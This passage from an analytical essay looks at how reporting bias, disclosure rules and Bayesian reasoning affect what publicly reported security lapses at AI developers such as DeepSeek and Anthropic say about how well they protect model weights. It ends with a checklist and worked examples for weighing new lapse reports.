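Security firms also choose what to publish. *A tale of two cybers* analysed 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them by commercial firms. It described the commercial reports as mainly marketing and found that they neglected attacks on charities, activists and other groups that cannot afford the firms' services. A researcher at one such firm said that a case needs "something unique" to get into a public report, and that a well-known victim also helps. The study did not cover AI companies' lapses,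 but the same incentives presumably apply, since an open database at an obscure start-up would bring a security firm less attention than one at DeepSeek.

News coverage favours striking cases as well. Cyentia Institute compared its main data with incidents from a service that monitors current reports, and the median loss was about 30 times as high in the service's incidents. People who learn about security mainly from the news therefore hear about incidents that are more damaging than usual.

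Disclosure rules also distort comparisons. Cyentia attributed the high rate of known incidents at public bodies to stricter disclosure rules, so an organisation can look worse only because the law requires it to disclose more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mandatory reporting rules for AI incidents are in the European Union. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of AI incidents that rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, and calls them severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and the laws apply only above high thresholds. Those counts cover many kinds of harm besides security lapses, but companies have the same reasons not to report lapses.

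### Comparing DeepSeek with American developers

Nobody has examined DeepSeek and its American rivals in the same way, so the open database doesn't show that DeepSeek has worse security. Wiz scanned DeepSeek's servers in January 2025 and published no comparable results for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It included Anthropic and other private companies in a later survey, but searched their code on GitHub rather than their servers.

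Counting reported lapses would not help. Anthropic has had more well-known lapses than DeepSeek, but it also publishes more about its failures, and Western journalists follow it closely. Lapses at Chinese companies may be less likely to reach English-speaking readers. Christey and Martin noted that flaw databases had trouble keeping up with reports in other languages, and the same is probably true of the press.

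The number of incidents depends on who is counting. Christey and Martin found that one database might list ten flaws as one entry while another listed them as ten. Anthropic's source-map leaks could likewise count as one unresolved problem or two lapses. Christey and Martin also warned that vague reports often get the worst possible severity score. Someone scoring the DeepSeek lapse could make the same mistake by treating file theft as a fact, though Wiz never tested it.

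The open database still suggests that DeepSeek had a serious gap in basic security in January 2025. A company that regularly scanned its own public addresses should have found a database that outsiders found within minutes. It is unknown whether DeepSeek's rivals had similar gaps at the time, or whether DeepSeek still has one.

### What a clean record is worth

A developer with no reported lapses may be careful, or nobody may have looked. Take the earlier assumption that 75% of poorly protected developers and 55% of well-protected ones leak secrets, and suppose that only one leak in five becomes public. The chance of having no reported leak is then 85% for a poorly protected developer and 89% for a well-protected one. Learning that a developer has a clean record lowers the probability of poor protection from 50% to

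(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.89) ≈ 49%.

The estimate would fall to 42% if four in five leaks became public, and only to 36% if all of them did. The absence of reported leaks is therefore better evidence about a company that outsiders examine constantly than about one they ignore, but it is weak evidence in both cases.

Liu and colleagues observed that breaches generally become public when an outsider detects them or when the company must report them because customers' data was lost. A covert theft of weights may involve neither, so it may never become public.

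### Criminals and states

How much a lapse matters also depends on which attackers the developer is supposed to stop. Protection against opportunistic criminals depends closely on basic security. Cyentia Institute found that misuse of valid accounts was the most common way into organisations throughout the past decade, occurring in 43% to 60% of incidents where the method was known. A developer that leaves working keys in public code is exposed to this kind of attack, at least on the systems the keys open.

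Such failures fall in the lower part of RAND's scale. RAND describes SL2 as mainly applying the fundamentals everywhere. At SL3, a developer must assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through an unknown software flaw. It must also have two independent layers of security and let people reach weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data.

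Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it, so a basic failure on a system that holds weights counts against its protection from every attacker. A state can use an exposed key as easily as an amateur can. The absence of basic failures shows only that the system may have met the easiest requirements.

Suppose, for example, that 5% of developers could resist a leading state and that 65% of those have clean public records. Suppose that 60% of the other developers do too, because many of them are good at the basics. A clean record then raises the probability that a developer could resist a state from 5% to

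(0.05 × 0.65) ÷ (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 5.4%.

An ordinary lapse would not much lower the estimated chance that a developer could keep out a determined state. The main reason for doubt is that this is extremely hard to do. Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 in 2025, which implies that they could not do it, whether or not their websites had lapses.

AI may be blurring this distinction between attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses show that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. If an amateur with a good model can do what used to take a professional team, more people will be able to turn a small lapse into a serious intrusion. A leaked key would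 then be more dangerous, but no better as evidence of the company's security habits.

### Weighing a new report

Someone reading about a new lapse can ask the following questions in order.

1. Which system had the lapse? A blog, a customer database, a code repository and a model store are very different places. It also matters whether the developer or a supplier runs the system, and whether the developer publishes the weights anyway.
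2. What access did the lapse give? Reading old files, sending questions to a model, running commands on a server and downloading weights can all appear in the news as a "breach". What a researcher saw should count for more than what a researcher thought might be possible.
3. How near was it to the weights? If the access included the weight files, the lapse is direct evidence that those weights were unsafe. Otherwise, an intruder would have needed further steps, and the question is whether anyone has shown that those steps would work.
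4. How rare is such a lapse among careful companies? The likelihood ratio depends on how much more often careless ones have it.
5. Has it happened before? A repeat after a promised fix counts for more than the original mistake, but several lapses with one cause are not independent.
6. How did the company respond? Cancelling a key within hours, checking whether anyone used it and publishing the result are good signs.

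In March 2026, outsiders could read unpublished files in the content store of Anthropic's website. This lapse should only slightly change an estimate of how well the company protects its weights, because nobody has described a route from the content store to the weights and other well-known companies have made similar mistakes. The similar Claude Code leak a few days later and the fact that a reporter noticed the problem before Anthropic did both count slightly against the company. If we assume that 20% of poorly protected developers and 18% of well-protected ones would have such a lapse, it raises the probability of poor weight protection from 50% to 53%.

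The Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted fork leads to the opposite result, because anyone who had it could probably download private models without breaking into anything else. Such a lapse is probably rare among careful companies. Assuming it occurs at 6% of companies that protect their weights poorly and 1% of those that protect them well, it raises the probability that this company protects its weights poorly from 50% to 86%. It is unknown whether such a lapse had happened there before, and Wiz did not report how quickly the company cancelled the token.
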